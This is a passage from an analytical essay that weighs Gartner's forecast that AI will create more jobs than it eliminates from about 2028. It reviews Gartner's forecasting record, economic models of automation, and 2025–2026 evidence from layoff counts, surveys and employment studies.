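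Gartner's advice may have contributed slightly to the deferrals. In both releases, Gartner recommended that chief information officers, who oversee IT, start "restraining new hiring", especially for simple work. A year later, it named deferred hiring as one of AI's most significant effects on the job market in 2026.

Gartner (2024) also predicted that by the end of 2026, 20 per cent of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, eliminating more than half of their middle-management positions. If one employee in twenty is a middle manager and the organisations making these cuts are of average size, the prediction implies at least 11 million lost posts, five times Gartner's estimate of all the jobs AI eliminated in 2026. The prediction has almost certainly failed, unless the firms that made such cuts are mostly small.

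### The moving date

The crossover date has shifted less than the size of the gain. Gartner's own publications, from the November 2025 analysis by Poitevin and colleagues to the May 2026 release, put it at 2028 or 2028–2029. The evidence for 2027 is weaker. NDTV's *AI To Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates By 2027* (2025) also gives that date, but the story came from a syndicated feed, so it is probably the same IANS report. A reporter could have arrived at 2027 by assuming that an effect "neutral through 2026" must turn positive the year after. A spread of a year or two, even counting the 2029 that Computerworld reported, is normal for a forecast like this, but the move from 2020 to 2028 is much harder to excuse.

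### How reliable are Gartner's predictions in general?

Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Predictions for 2015 and Beyond* advised readers to use its predictions as "planning assumptions", much as a company might assume an exchange rate when it draws up a budget. It told them to give distant predictions a lower probability than near ones, and to watch for "near-term flags", early signs that a prediction is coming true or failing. Gartner's research also carries a notice that it consists of opinions, not statements of fact. When Tech Monitor asked about the reliability of analysts' predictions, Gartner pointed to its "rigorous" peer review.

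This advice is sensible. One of Gartner's predictions for 2015 was that by 2018 digital business would need 50 per cent fewer business process workers, the people who carry out routine office procedures, "compared with traditional models". Nobody could measure that, but Gartner also named a flag, 20 per cent higher unemployment among semi-skilled process workers by 2016. Unemployment in the United States and the European Union was falling at the time, so a client who followed the advice would have had good reason to doubt the prediction two years before its deadline. For the 2028 crossover, Gartner's estimate of jobs created and eliminated in 2027 could serve as a flag, if it publishes one.

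The argument is weaker as a defence of Gartner's record. A planning assumption can be wrong in detail and still be useful, but it has to point in roughly the right direction. A company that planned around the 2014 forecast would have prepared for the opposite of what Gartner told it to expect in 2017. Gartner's way of choosing its top predictions may also favour dramatic ones. Its analysts picked the ten for 2015 from more than 160 candidates, and the criteria they named were relevance, impact and audience appeal, not likelihood.

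There seems to be no systematic study of Gartner's job forecasts. The closest is a 1997 internal review, described in Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?*, in which Gartner judged 71 per cent of 400 planning assumptions from 1992 to be accurate. The rate ranged from 68 per cent for business software to 73 per cent for computer platforms and operating systems. Gartner was assessing its own predictions, and the percentage means little without knowing how difficult they were, since a forecaster can score well by making obvious predictions.

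Computerworld checked past predictions by Gartner and its competitors and found that the firms did very well on established technology such as mainframes and storage, less well on new or fast-changing fields, and badly on sudden large events. They usually got the direction of a trend right but were less reliable on details and over longer periods. In 1991, for example, Gartner expected most leading software design tools to support a newer style of programming by 1994, but this took until 1998. A forecast of AI's net effect on world employment several years ahead is the kind of prediction that analysts tended to get wrong. Two sudden large events, the pandemic and the arrival of ChatGPT, also fell between the 2017 forecast and its final target year.

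Some of Gartner's competitors publish reviews of how accurate their forecasts were. Forrester does so every year, most recently in *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?*. Nucleus Research claimed a success rate of 94.2 per cent in its *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* and dared Gartner to disclose its own, but this was promotional and is poor evidence of accuracy. Gartner does keep a public list of corrections, *Corrections 2025*, which mostly covers errors such as misspelt vendor names and mislabelled charts. In December 2025 the list included a revision to a report on layoffs, made to clarify that factors other than AI contribute to them. The entries for October to December 2025, the months in which the forecast of half a billion jobs disappeared from Gartner's conference release, do not mention that forecast.

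## How could AI create more jobs than it eliminates?

Gartner's record is a reason to distrust its numbers, but its argument could still be sound. Most of it comes from economic ideas that researchers have tested on cotton mills, steelworks and car factories, and the rest is an assumption about what AI will be unable to do.

### Gartner's reasons

Gartner expects the new jobs to come from three sources, according to *AI-led job cuts don’t always mean stronger ROI*. Higher productivity should raise demand for some existing roles. Companies will also need people to introduce and manage AI, for instance in change management. Finally, AI should make new business models possible, much as online shopping created work for delivery drivers. Gartner also compares AI to Excel, which replaced old-fashioned bookkeeping but led to more financial analysts.

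Both comparisons are good examples of job creation, but Gartner's forecast is about net job creation. Online shopping also took business from high-street shops, and not everyone who lost a bookkeeping job became an analyst.

In 2018, HfS pointed out that a retailer that automates to save money won't spend all of the savings on new staff. The same limit applies to the jobs in running AI. Total employment grows only if the company sells more or someone spends the savings on other things that take labour to produce.

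In a 5 May release about autonomous business, Gartner (2026) also said it expects net job creation "driven by new forms of work that AI cannot absorb". Poitevin named demographic decline and "high-stakes, trust-dependent consumer moments" as lasting reasons why companies will need people. She presumably means moments such as hearing a diagnosis or settling a large insurance claim.

Demographic decline is an odd reason to expect AI to create jobs. An ageing country will need more carers whether or not AI exists, so those jobs shouldn't be credited to AI. A shortage of workers does make automation less painful, because companies can cut posts as people retire, but that doesn't create jobs. Similarly, trust mostly protects jobs that people already have. Predicting work that "AI cannot absorb" comes close to restating the forecast, because plenty of new work that only people can do would already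 mean plenty of new jobs.

### Four scenarios and a call centre

Gartner's *Use This Framework to Anticipate The Impact of AI on Jobs* sets out the four scenarios that Poitevin presented in Barcelona in 2025:

| | Work stays much the same | Work changes substantially |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does the work** | Fewer workers, who do what AI can't | Few or no workers, in an "AI-first" business |
| **People work with AI** | Many workers, who get more done | Many workers, who take on harder problems |

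Gartner argues that a company that aims for one scenario usually ends up with all four, because of what it calls ripple effects. In its customer service example, a company tries to cut staff by having customers solve their problems with an AI assistant. It then needs fewer representatives to talk to customers, but more people to manage the assistant and make sure it can answer a growing range of questions. Experienced representatives help teach the assistant to handle rare problems. Others move into designing the service and tailoring it to individual customers, and representatives may get sales targets.

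The example shows that cutting one role can raise demand for others, but it contains no numbers. Suppose the company had 100 representatives and AI took over 60 per cent of their work, leaving 40. If the company hired ten people to manage the assistant and five to redesign the service, it would employ 55. To keep employment at 100, the other 45 jobs would have to come from growth, perhaps because better service or the new sales targets brought in more business. Some of the new work would also shrink over time as the assistant learned to handle more of the rare problems left to the representatives.

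### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out a model for adding up such effects. It treats production as a series of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales, and either people or machines (including software) can do each task.

Automation affects the demand for labour in two opposite ways. It reduces demand when machines take over tasks from people (the displacement effect), and it increases demand for people in the remaining tasks when cheaper production lets the economy grow (the productivity effect). Technology can also increase demand by creating new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect). Computers, for example, created a need for database designers.

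Acemoglu and Restrepo compare the effects using the wage bill, the total that employers pay for labour. It equals value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases) multiplied by the share that goes to labour. Suppose an industry has value added of $100 million and pays 60 per cent of it to workers, so the wage bill is $60 million. If automation cuts labour's share to 54 per cent, value added has to grow by 11 per cent to keep the wage bill at $60 million. If it grows by only 5 per cent, the wage bill falls to $56.7 million, even though the industry has become more productive. New tasks could make up the difference by raising labour's share again.

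Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than excellent automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo call technologies "so-so" if they are just good enough to replace people but save little money. Such technologies displace just as many workers, with hardly any productivity effect to offset the losses. One of their examples is automated customer service, which Gartner uses to show how AI creates work. They were writing in 2019 about cruder systems, and a good AI assistant in 2026 may save much more.

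But Gartner's own survey of 350 executives suggests that so-so automation is still common. Companies with modest or negative returns from autonomous technology had cut staff at nearly the same rate as companies with higher returns. Gartner sees this as a reason not to rely on layoffs. It also counts against Gartner's forecast, because companies that cut jobs without earning a return have little extra money to pay for new ones.

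The model also suggests a better version of Gartner's point about demographics. When workers are scarce and expensive, replacing them saves more money, so the productivity effect is larger. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this might explain why automation seems to have had better effects on labour demand in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing rapidly, than in the United States.

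American history provides evidence for all three effects. As horse-drawn machines spread through farming between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of value added there fell from 33 to 17 per cent. But the economy shifted towards industry, which used far more labour for each dollar of output, and new factory jobs raised labour's share in industry from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890. For the period since the Second World War, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how much each effect added to the US wage bill per person, or took from it, in an average year:

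| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Growth of wage bill per person, including smaller effects | +2.5% | +1.33% |

In the American economy, new tasks almost exactly offset the work lost to automation in the four decades before 1987. After that, automation displaced workers' labor twice as fast as new tasks restored demand for it. Total wages still grew because productivity did, but much more slowly, and they have barely grown since 2000. Gartner therefore expects AI to restore a balance that was lost before modern AI arrived.

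Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these estimates from changes in labour's share of value added in each industry, without observing tasks directly. They removed the part of those changes that wages and the cost of capital could explain, then treated the remaining falls as displacement and the remaining rises as reinstatement. Anything else that lowers labour's share, such as weaker unions, would look like automation. The wage bill can also rise without any increase in jobs, if the same number of people earn more.

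### When do lower prices create jobs?

Automation can even raise employment in the industry that automates, if it makes the product cheaper and sales rise enough as a result. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

A hypothetical industry employs 100 translators, and their pay is its only cost. AI reduces the labour needed for each page by 20 per cent, and competition forces the translators to pass the whole saving on to customers, so the price falls to 0.8 times its old level. If the elasticity of demand is *e*, sales are multiplied by 0.8^(−*e*). Because each page takes 0.8 times as much labour, employment is multiplied by 0.8 × 0.8^(−*e*) = 0.8^(1−*e*).

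| Elasticity | Change in sales | Change in employment | Change in employment if half the saving reaches customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | −16% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% | −11% |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% | −6% |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the industry ends up with 112 translators, although each page takes less work. At 0.5 it has 89.

The last column shows that employment also depends on how much of the saving reaches customers. If weak competition lets the translation agencies keep half of it, the price falls by only 10 per cent, and employment drops at all three elasticities. Demand would need an elasticity above about 2.1 to prevent job losses. If the agencies keep all of it, 20 translators lose their jobs whatever the elasticity. The price would also fall by only 10 per cent if labour made up half the industry's costs and the other half stayed the same, or if half the saving went on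 fees to the AI supplier. The money that doesn't reach customers may still create jobs elsewhere, but not for translators.

This fits Gartner's expectation of a net loss in the public sector, where lower costs don't bring in more customers. In software, lower costs may increase demand enough to add jobs. In the translators' example, an elasticity of about 1.3 would raise employment by 7 per cent, the net growth that Gartner's figures imply for the technology industry by 2030. The comparison is loose because some of that growth will come from building AI.

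Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that rising productivity can be accompanied by job growth in an industry at first and job losses later. During the nineteenth century, American cotton workers became nearly thirty times as productive, but consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, so the industry needed about three times as much labour. Later, as productivity kept rising, employment in mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics fell from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of the losses.

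Bessen's explanation is that people eventually have enough cloth. When cloth is expensive, a family buys only the clothes it needs most. When the price falls, the family buys much more, first a second set of clothes and then curtains. Once it has most of what it wants, further price drops add few purchases. By his rough estimates, the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

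AI should therefore add jobs where people want far more of something than they can afford, which may be true of legal advice, health care and custom software. Bessen gives the example of software that searches legal documents for evidence. It took over some of paralegals' work, yet the number of paralegals grew as the market for the software boomed. But he limits his argument to the next ten or twenty years, partly because demand in these markets may eventually be met too. Cotton took more than a century to go through the whole cycle, and if AI cuts costs faster, the years of job growth could be shorter.

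He adds a more basic condition, that AI must not replace people completely. If translating a page takes no human labour, demand for translation can grow a hundredfold without creating any jobs. Bessen thought complete replacement unlikely in the near term because it had been so rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he attributed the disappearance of only one, lift operators, mainly to automation. He also reasoned that AI "fails miserably" at many of the tasks people do, a claim that was much easier to defend in 2019 than it is now.

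### New kinds of work since 1940

Demand can enlarge existing occupations, but much of today's work did not exist a few generations ago. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) linked eight decades of new job titles to US census records and found that most current employment is in specialities that have appeared since 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo similarly report that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

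This is the best historical support for Gartner's position, because nobody in 1940 could have listed those jobs. Critics who ask Gartner to name the jobs AI will create are asking for something forecasters have rarely managed. But a new title can be a new name for old work, and the figure reflects eighty years of change, so it is hardly evidence that new work will outpace losses within two years of 2026.

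Autor and colleagues also used patents to separate inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from those that augment its work. New work tends to appear where technology makes an occupation's output more valuable, or where demand for that output rises. Automation slows the appearance of new work. Occupations often experience both automation and augmentation at once, so *New Frontiers* compares the two and finds that augmentation raises demand for an occupation's labour while automation lowers it. Over the last four decades, the harm from automation has grown, but the benefit from augmentation has not. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a different method, and their findings are consistent with this.

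AI's effect on jobs therefore depends heavily on whether companies use it to help staff or to replace them. Poitevin told Gibson that the most advanced organisations see AI as "a catalyst to reinvent operations" and not as a replacement for labour. If she is right and other companies follow, the historical pattern supports Gartner's forecast, though companies that mainly want lower costs have little reason to follow.

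### Could AI do the new jobs too?

All this history comes from a time when machines could do only some of what people do. When technology created a new task, people usually got it because machines couldn't do it. Acemoglu and Restrepo build this into their model by defining "new tasks" as only those in which people have the advantage. They acknowledge in a footnote that technology also creates new tasks better suited to machines, but they leave these out. New tasks always raise demand for labour in their model, partly because of this definition.

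Gartner's argument is weakest on whether people or AI will do the new tasks that companies create. Even in its customer-service example, where a service representative is given a sales target, Gartner notes in passing that the representative may be "an AI agent or human".

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why AI could routinely do new jobs as soon as they appear. They break jobs down into very small mental operations and argue that new jobs only combine old operations in new ways. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI. This seemingly new occupation consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. If AI can perform each of these operations and string them together, it can also do the new job.

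How close AI is to this depends on how long and how open-ended a task it can complete. In late 2026, AI agents can plan, write and test code for long software tasks with little supervision. They do best when a test can show whether the result is right, and no such test exists for deciding what to build or whether a product is worth selling. The software job market seems to reflect this difference. Martins reports that traditional computer programming jobs are declining while demand is surging for engineers who can manage AI. Those new jobs are safe only as long as AI is bad at managing AI, and companies already use some agents to assign and check the work of other agents.

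Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that AI will be able to handle increasingly demanding tasks. The effect on workers depends on whether enough harder tasks always remain. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can perform every task people can.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
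|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last case, wages recover because companies eventually build so many machines that people become scarce again in the tasks machines can't do. Korinek and Suh's cases are illustrations rather than forecasts. They took the 5 and 20 years from an estimate that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI, gave in May 2023. The early end of his range is 2028, the year from which Gartner expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates.

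The table shows wages rather than jobs because everyone in the model keeps working at whatever wage employers will pay. But real people won't work for less than they can live on, and many countries have minimum wages, so a collapse in market wages would probably lead to job losses, though a smaller fall might not. Gartner's forecast counts jobs regardless of pay, so it could come true even if workers became worse off.

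### Would people still have work?

Economists have long used the principle of comparative advantage to answer the fear that machines will become better at everything. Under this principle, two parties gain from trade even if one is better at every task, because each can concentrate on the tasks for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose that in an hour, a unit of computing power can draft 20 contracts or sort 40 complaints, and a person can draft one contract or sort four complaints. AI is faster at both. But in the time AI takes to draft a contract, it could sort only two complaints, while the person could sort four in the time they take to draft one. So the person should sort complaints, which frees computing power for contracts.

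The person has a job, but the pay depends on the cost of computing power. An hour of the person's sorting saves a tenth of a unit of computing power. If a unit costs $50 an hour, no employer will pay the person more than $5 an hour. If the cost falls to $10, the most an employer will pay is $1.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches this conclusion for an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. In that economy, wages end up tied to the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. Comparative advantage doesn't keep essential work for people either, because the economy couldn't keep growing if that work depended on a fixed number of people, so companies would use AI there as well. As computing power expands, labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

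Restrepo still expects workers as a group to earn at least as much as they did before, because they could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. They probably disagree because they make different assumptions about what workers need besides their own skills. Restrepo compares his AI economy with an earlier one that had no computing power, so workers lose nothing by withdrawing into the zone. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with plenty of machinery that raises their pay, and they lose that benefit once the machines can run without them. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources such as land and energy. Real workers need both, which weakens his case that their pay would hold up.

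Another possible source of work is a preference for human service, which is close to Gartner's point about trust. Korinek and Suh discuss "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, that a society might keep for people even when machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing. But they doubt the preference would always last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human judges, it would be hard to defend keeping the humans. Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked "the human touch".

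Restrepo thinks people may keep much of the work that growth doesn't depend on, which could include hospitality, live performance and customer support. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo's paper is more tentative and calls it an "intriguing possibility". In his model, though, companies leave such work to people because so many want to do it that their pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

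For the next few years, the most relevant limit is the supply of computing power. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's AI chips and other computers could perform at most about 10^21 operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^16 to 10^18, so the world's computing power equaled that of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This comparison greatly understates what AI can do, because capacity has grown a great deal since then and AI can write a page of text with far less computation than a brain would use. Even so, there aren't yet enough chips for companies to replace billions of workers.

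A shortage of chips would also make the change gentler. If computing power is the bottleneck, companies first automate the tasks that are cheapest to automate, and workers have time to move to others. If chips are plentiful and AI's ability is the bottleneck, each breakthrough can eliminate a whole category of work almost at once. Korinek and Suh add that even when chips are scarce, wages fall at first as companies install more of them, and recover only after all the displaced workers have moved to tasks that AI can't do.

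Gartner forecasts that spending on AI agent software will rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $376.3 billion in 2027, so it doesn't seem to expect a shortage to hold companies back. Yet its job totals appear to imply that AI will eliminate fewer jobs each year after 2026. For both forecasts to be right, most of those agents would have to work alongside people who keep their jobs, or do work that nobody does today.

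## How many jobs has AI eliminated so far?

Gartner estimates that AI eliminated 2.2 million jobs in 2026, or about one in every thousand jobs in the workforce its model appears to cover. Nobody counts these losses directly, so researchers infer them from the reasons employers give for layoffs, surveys of executives and economy-wide employment statistics. Gartner's survey suggests that most large companies using advanced AI are already cutting staff, while the employment statistics barely show an effect. Both findings can be true because a loss of one job in a thousand is too small for economists to distinguish from normal fluctuations in the labour market.

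### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of announced layoffs. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts between January and November 2026, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026). HRD America's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of those cuts. They have cited AI for 214,218 cuts since 2023, two thirds of them in 2026.

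The figures for August and September in this table are what remains after subtracting the other months.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
| January–July 2026 | 112,713 | 477,033 | 24% |
| August–September 2026 | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
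| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The monthly number depends heavily on which large companies happen to announce their plans, so the low figure in August and the higher one in November don't reflect changes in what AI can do. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, notes that earlier in the year these were mainly technology companies such as Block, Snap and Atlassian. In November, makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts, more than in any month since at least 2012, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, had just said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. This plan probably accounts for much of the month's AI total, although many of the jobs may exist for several more years.

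Insurers also announced a monthly record of 5,711 job cuts, slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate named AI as a factor in its cuts. Challenger appears to assign each cut a single reason, so if AI is one of several causes of a layoff plan, either all of the plan's cuts are counted as AI cuts or none are.

The firm classifies announced layoffs using data on mass layoffs from state labour departments, according to notes on the series from CME Group (2025), which runs financial exchanges. CME Group warns that the count leaves out jobs that companies eliminate in small batches over a longer period. The count also does not separate layoffs from attrition, in which a company leaves posts empty when people quit or retire.

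Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for July shows how much the count of AI job cuts depends on the employer's wording. Visa announced a 7 per cent job reduction as part of an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger classed the cuts as AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, but hospital leaders called this misleading. Challenger put the posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" because the hospital didn't make clear what the product was.

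If Montefiore's software does use AI, there is a stronger case for attributing the nurses' job losses to AI than those of Visa's staff, because the hospital already had the software, while Visa was describing what AI would do. Yet only Visa's cuts are in the AI total. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* attributed 54,836 cuts in 2025 to AI. Adding all 20,219 of that year's "possibly AI" cuts would have raised the total by 37 per cent.

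### Do companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway?

A company that hired too many people or has weak sales may prefer to describe its layoffs as modernisation, which critics call "AI washing". Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says that naming AI can please investors but put off current and future employees, and that companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively. Part of the rise from 54,694 cuts to 142,393 may therefore come from a greater willingness to mention AI. Challenger also expects companies to choose their words more carefully as regulation takes shape, which would make the count less useful.

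Some companies may instead have a motive to understate AI's role in job cuts. Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in early 2026, bringing its total since October 2025 to more than 30,000, while it was pushing into AI. It said the reason was to reduce bureaucracy, according to Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, a digest of a Fortune article. If AI was the real cause, a count based on Amazon's stated reason would miss a very large number of jobs lost to AI.

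The totals are consistent with AI washing but don't prove it. Compared with the same months of 2025, cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while cuts for all other reasons halved, from 1.1 million to 550,000. The end of mass layoffs in the US government explains a large part of the fall, but even excluding government, cuts for other reasons fell by more than a third. This would happen if companies had relabeled old kinds of layoffs, but also if AI had begun to displace workers in a year when employers had fewer other reasons to cut.

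Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Green (2026), in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, that labour statistics give no sign of AI taking over people's jobs on a large scale. This is consistent with Challenger's figure of 142,393 cuts over eleven months, which is smaller than the number of Americans who file new claims for unemployment benefit in a single week. *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that weekly claims recently fell to 181,000, the lowest since 1969.

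Gartner argued in *Forget Layoffs* that 79 per cent of "AI layoffs" have nothing to do with AI. If that share applied to the 142,393 cuts, only about 30,000 would be real losses to AI. But that estimate was for an earlier period, and AI agents can now do much more office work.

Any such correction also depends on what "because of AI" means. Suppose a software company dismisses 1,000 people to pay for AI chips. The chips don't do their work, so this isn't automation. But the company would have kept those employees if AI had never existed, so under a strict counterfactual AI did eliminate their jobs. An announcement that mentions "investment in AI" may refer to either kind of loss.

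### Gartner's survey of 350 executives

In a Gartner survey from the third quarter of 2025, about 80 per cent of organisations reported workforce reductions, which makes AI's effect look much greater. Every organisation surveyed had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and was piloting or had deployed AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technologies.

Eighty per cent of 350 organisations is 280, but nobody can calculate how many jobs were lost without knowing how many each one cut. If they employed 20,000 people each and cut an average of 0.5 per cent of their staff, the loss would be 28,000 jobs, and at 10 per cent it would be 560,000. An organisation that closed a team of 50 while hiring 200 people elsewhere might also have reported a reduction.

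The published results have no comparison group either. Very large companies cut staff somewhere in most years, so these 350 organisations need to be compared with similar ones that don't use the technology. If 75 per cent of the others had also made cuts, the technology would explain little. Computerworld reported that AI reduced headcount, but Gartner's release says only that the organisations "report workforce reductions", which doesn't establish the cause. Some were still running pilots, and a trial in one department is unlikely to have replaced many people. The survey also covered only the largest organisations, so its 80 per cent figure doesn't apply to the small and medium-sized businesses where many people work.

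Because organisations with high returns and those with poor returns had cut staff at nearly equal rates, Gartner concluded that layoffs "may create budget room" but "do not create return". The finding is good evidence that a company can't tell whether its AI is succeeding from the number of people it has dismissed, but it doesn't prove that layoffs fail to improve returns.

Surveys may find no link between job cuts and returns on AI partly because companies cut staff for different reasons. A struggling insurer that gets little from its AI agents might dismiss 500 people to limit its losses, while a thriving competitor might get so much from the same agents that it no longer needs 500 of its staff. Both would report cuts, one with poor returns and the other with high returns. A survey of many such pairs would find no link, even if every company was better off for having made the cuts. To find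 out whether cuts help companies, researchers would need to compare companies that were in similar shape before some of them cut jobs.

The comparison also treats a 1 per cent cut the same as a 20 per cent cut. It may have been made too early to capture savings that take a year or two to arrive, after severance pay and retraining. With so few organisations, it could miss moderate differences. If the high-return and low-return groups had 175 members each, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about eight percentage points.

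### Employment across whole economies

Employment statistics don't depend on how employers explain layoffs, so they avoid the problem of companies' motives. They also include jobs lost in small batches. To isolate AI's effect, researchers compare workers more exposed to AI with those less exposed, or the years since ChatGPT's release with earlier periods.

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If an economy of 100 workers goes from 50 clerks and 50 carers to 45 clerks and 55 carers, the mix has changed by five percentage points. Large-scale automation should speed up such changes, with fewer people working in the jobs most at risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the researchers' first results, which cover the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November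 2022. They found that the labour market was stable, and that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread.

Later updates reached much the same conclusion. By early 2026, the mix of jobs was still not changing fast enough to indicate a massive shift, and people from jobs highly exposed to AI were not staying unemployed longer. The latest analysis, dated 14 October 2026, found no clear link between AI and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

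The method would miss some kinds of job loss. If AI eliminated one job in a hundred in every occupation, the mix of occupations would not change. It would also change little if AI removed jobs in an occupation that was otherwise growing. The Budget Lab's results are strong evidence against rapid upheaval, but they provide little evidence about whether there has been a small loss.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces about their use of AI chatbots in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either, according to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), a business blog. The first version of their paper ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Because the records show what employers paid, the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about AI. But the chatbots of 2023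 and 2024 mostly answered questions and drafted text for a person to check, so they were a much less close substitute for an employee than an agent that completes a day's programming by itself.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a study in March 2026 by its economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. They compared unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI with unemployment among those with little exposure. The gap had changed little since late 2022, and the change was not statistically significant. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effect on work, though the result agrees with the Danish and Yale findings. Unemployment figures also miss some job losses, since a dismissed translator who takes a job in a shop or stops looking for work isn't counted as unemployed.

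The least reassuring of these studies is *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo. It also used data on how people use Claude, and compared 321 American occupations before and after 2023. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in highly exposed occupations fell by 6.7 per cent relative to the others. The fall was 24.3 per cent among service workers, and there was no significant effect among top earners.

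| Study | Place and period | Comparison | Effect on jobs | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | United States, from November 2022 to 2026 | Occupational mix now and in earlier periods | No clear effect | Not measured |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, 2023–2024 | Chatbot users and non-users, before and after adoption | None on hours | None found |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | United States, from late 2022 to early 2026 | Unemployment of exposed and unexposed workers | Small, not significant | Not part of this comparison |
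| Edlich and Slok | United States, 2015–2025 | High- and low-exposure occupations, before and after 2023 | None detected | Real wage growth down 6.7% |

Edlich and Slok take their result to mean that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs. If so, a count of eliminated jobs would miss most of the harm to workers. But their wage finding is less secure than their employment finding. Severe labour shortages after the pandemic pushed up pay for many low-wage American jobs, and those rises then faded. If the service jobs exposed to AI had unusually large rises, the slowdown afterwards would look like an effect of AI. The Danish researchers, who could follow individual workers, found no such fall in pay.

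Some occupations exposed to AI are growing. In a Pew Research Center analysis, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, Smith (2026) reported that men's employment had risen faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, mainly because of workers without a bachelor's degree. AI may still have eliminated jobs in these occupations, since they might have grown faster without it, but their growth is hard to reconcile with large-scale replacement.

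An average for all ages can also hide losses among young workers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found worse job prospects for graduates in exposed subjects.

The American economy of late 2026 has few layoffs but also weak hiring. Unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). But November payroll growth fell 92,000 jobs short of forecasts, and statisticians sharply reduced their figures for earlier months, according to *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026). *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.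 Neither Challenger's count nor unemployment benefit claims include jobs that companies never filled. Gartner would count at least some of these missing jobs separately, as deferred jobs, though slow hiring may have causes other than AI.

### Do the losses last?

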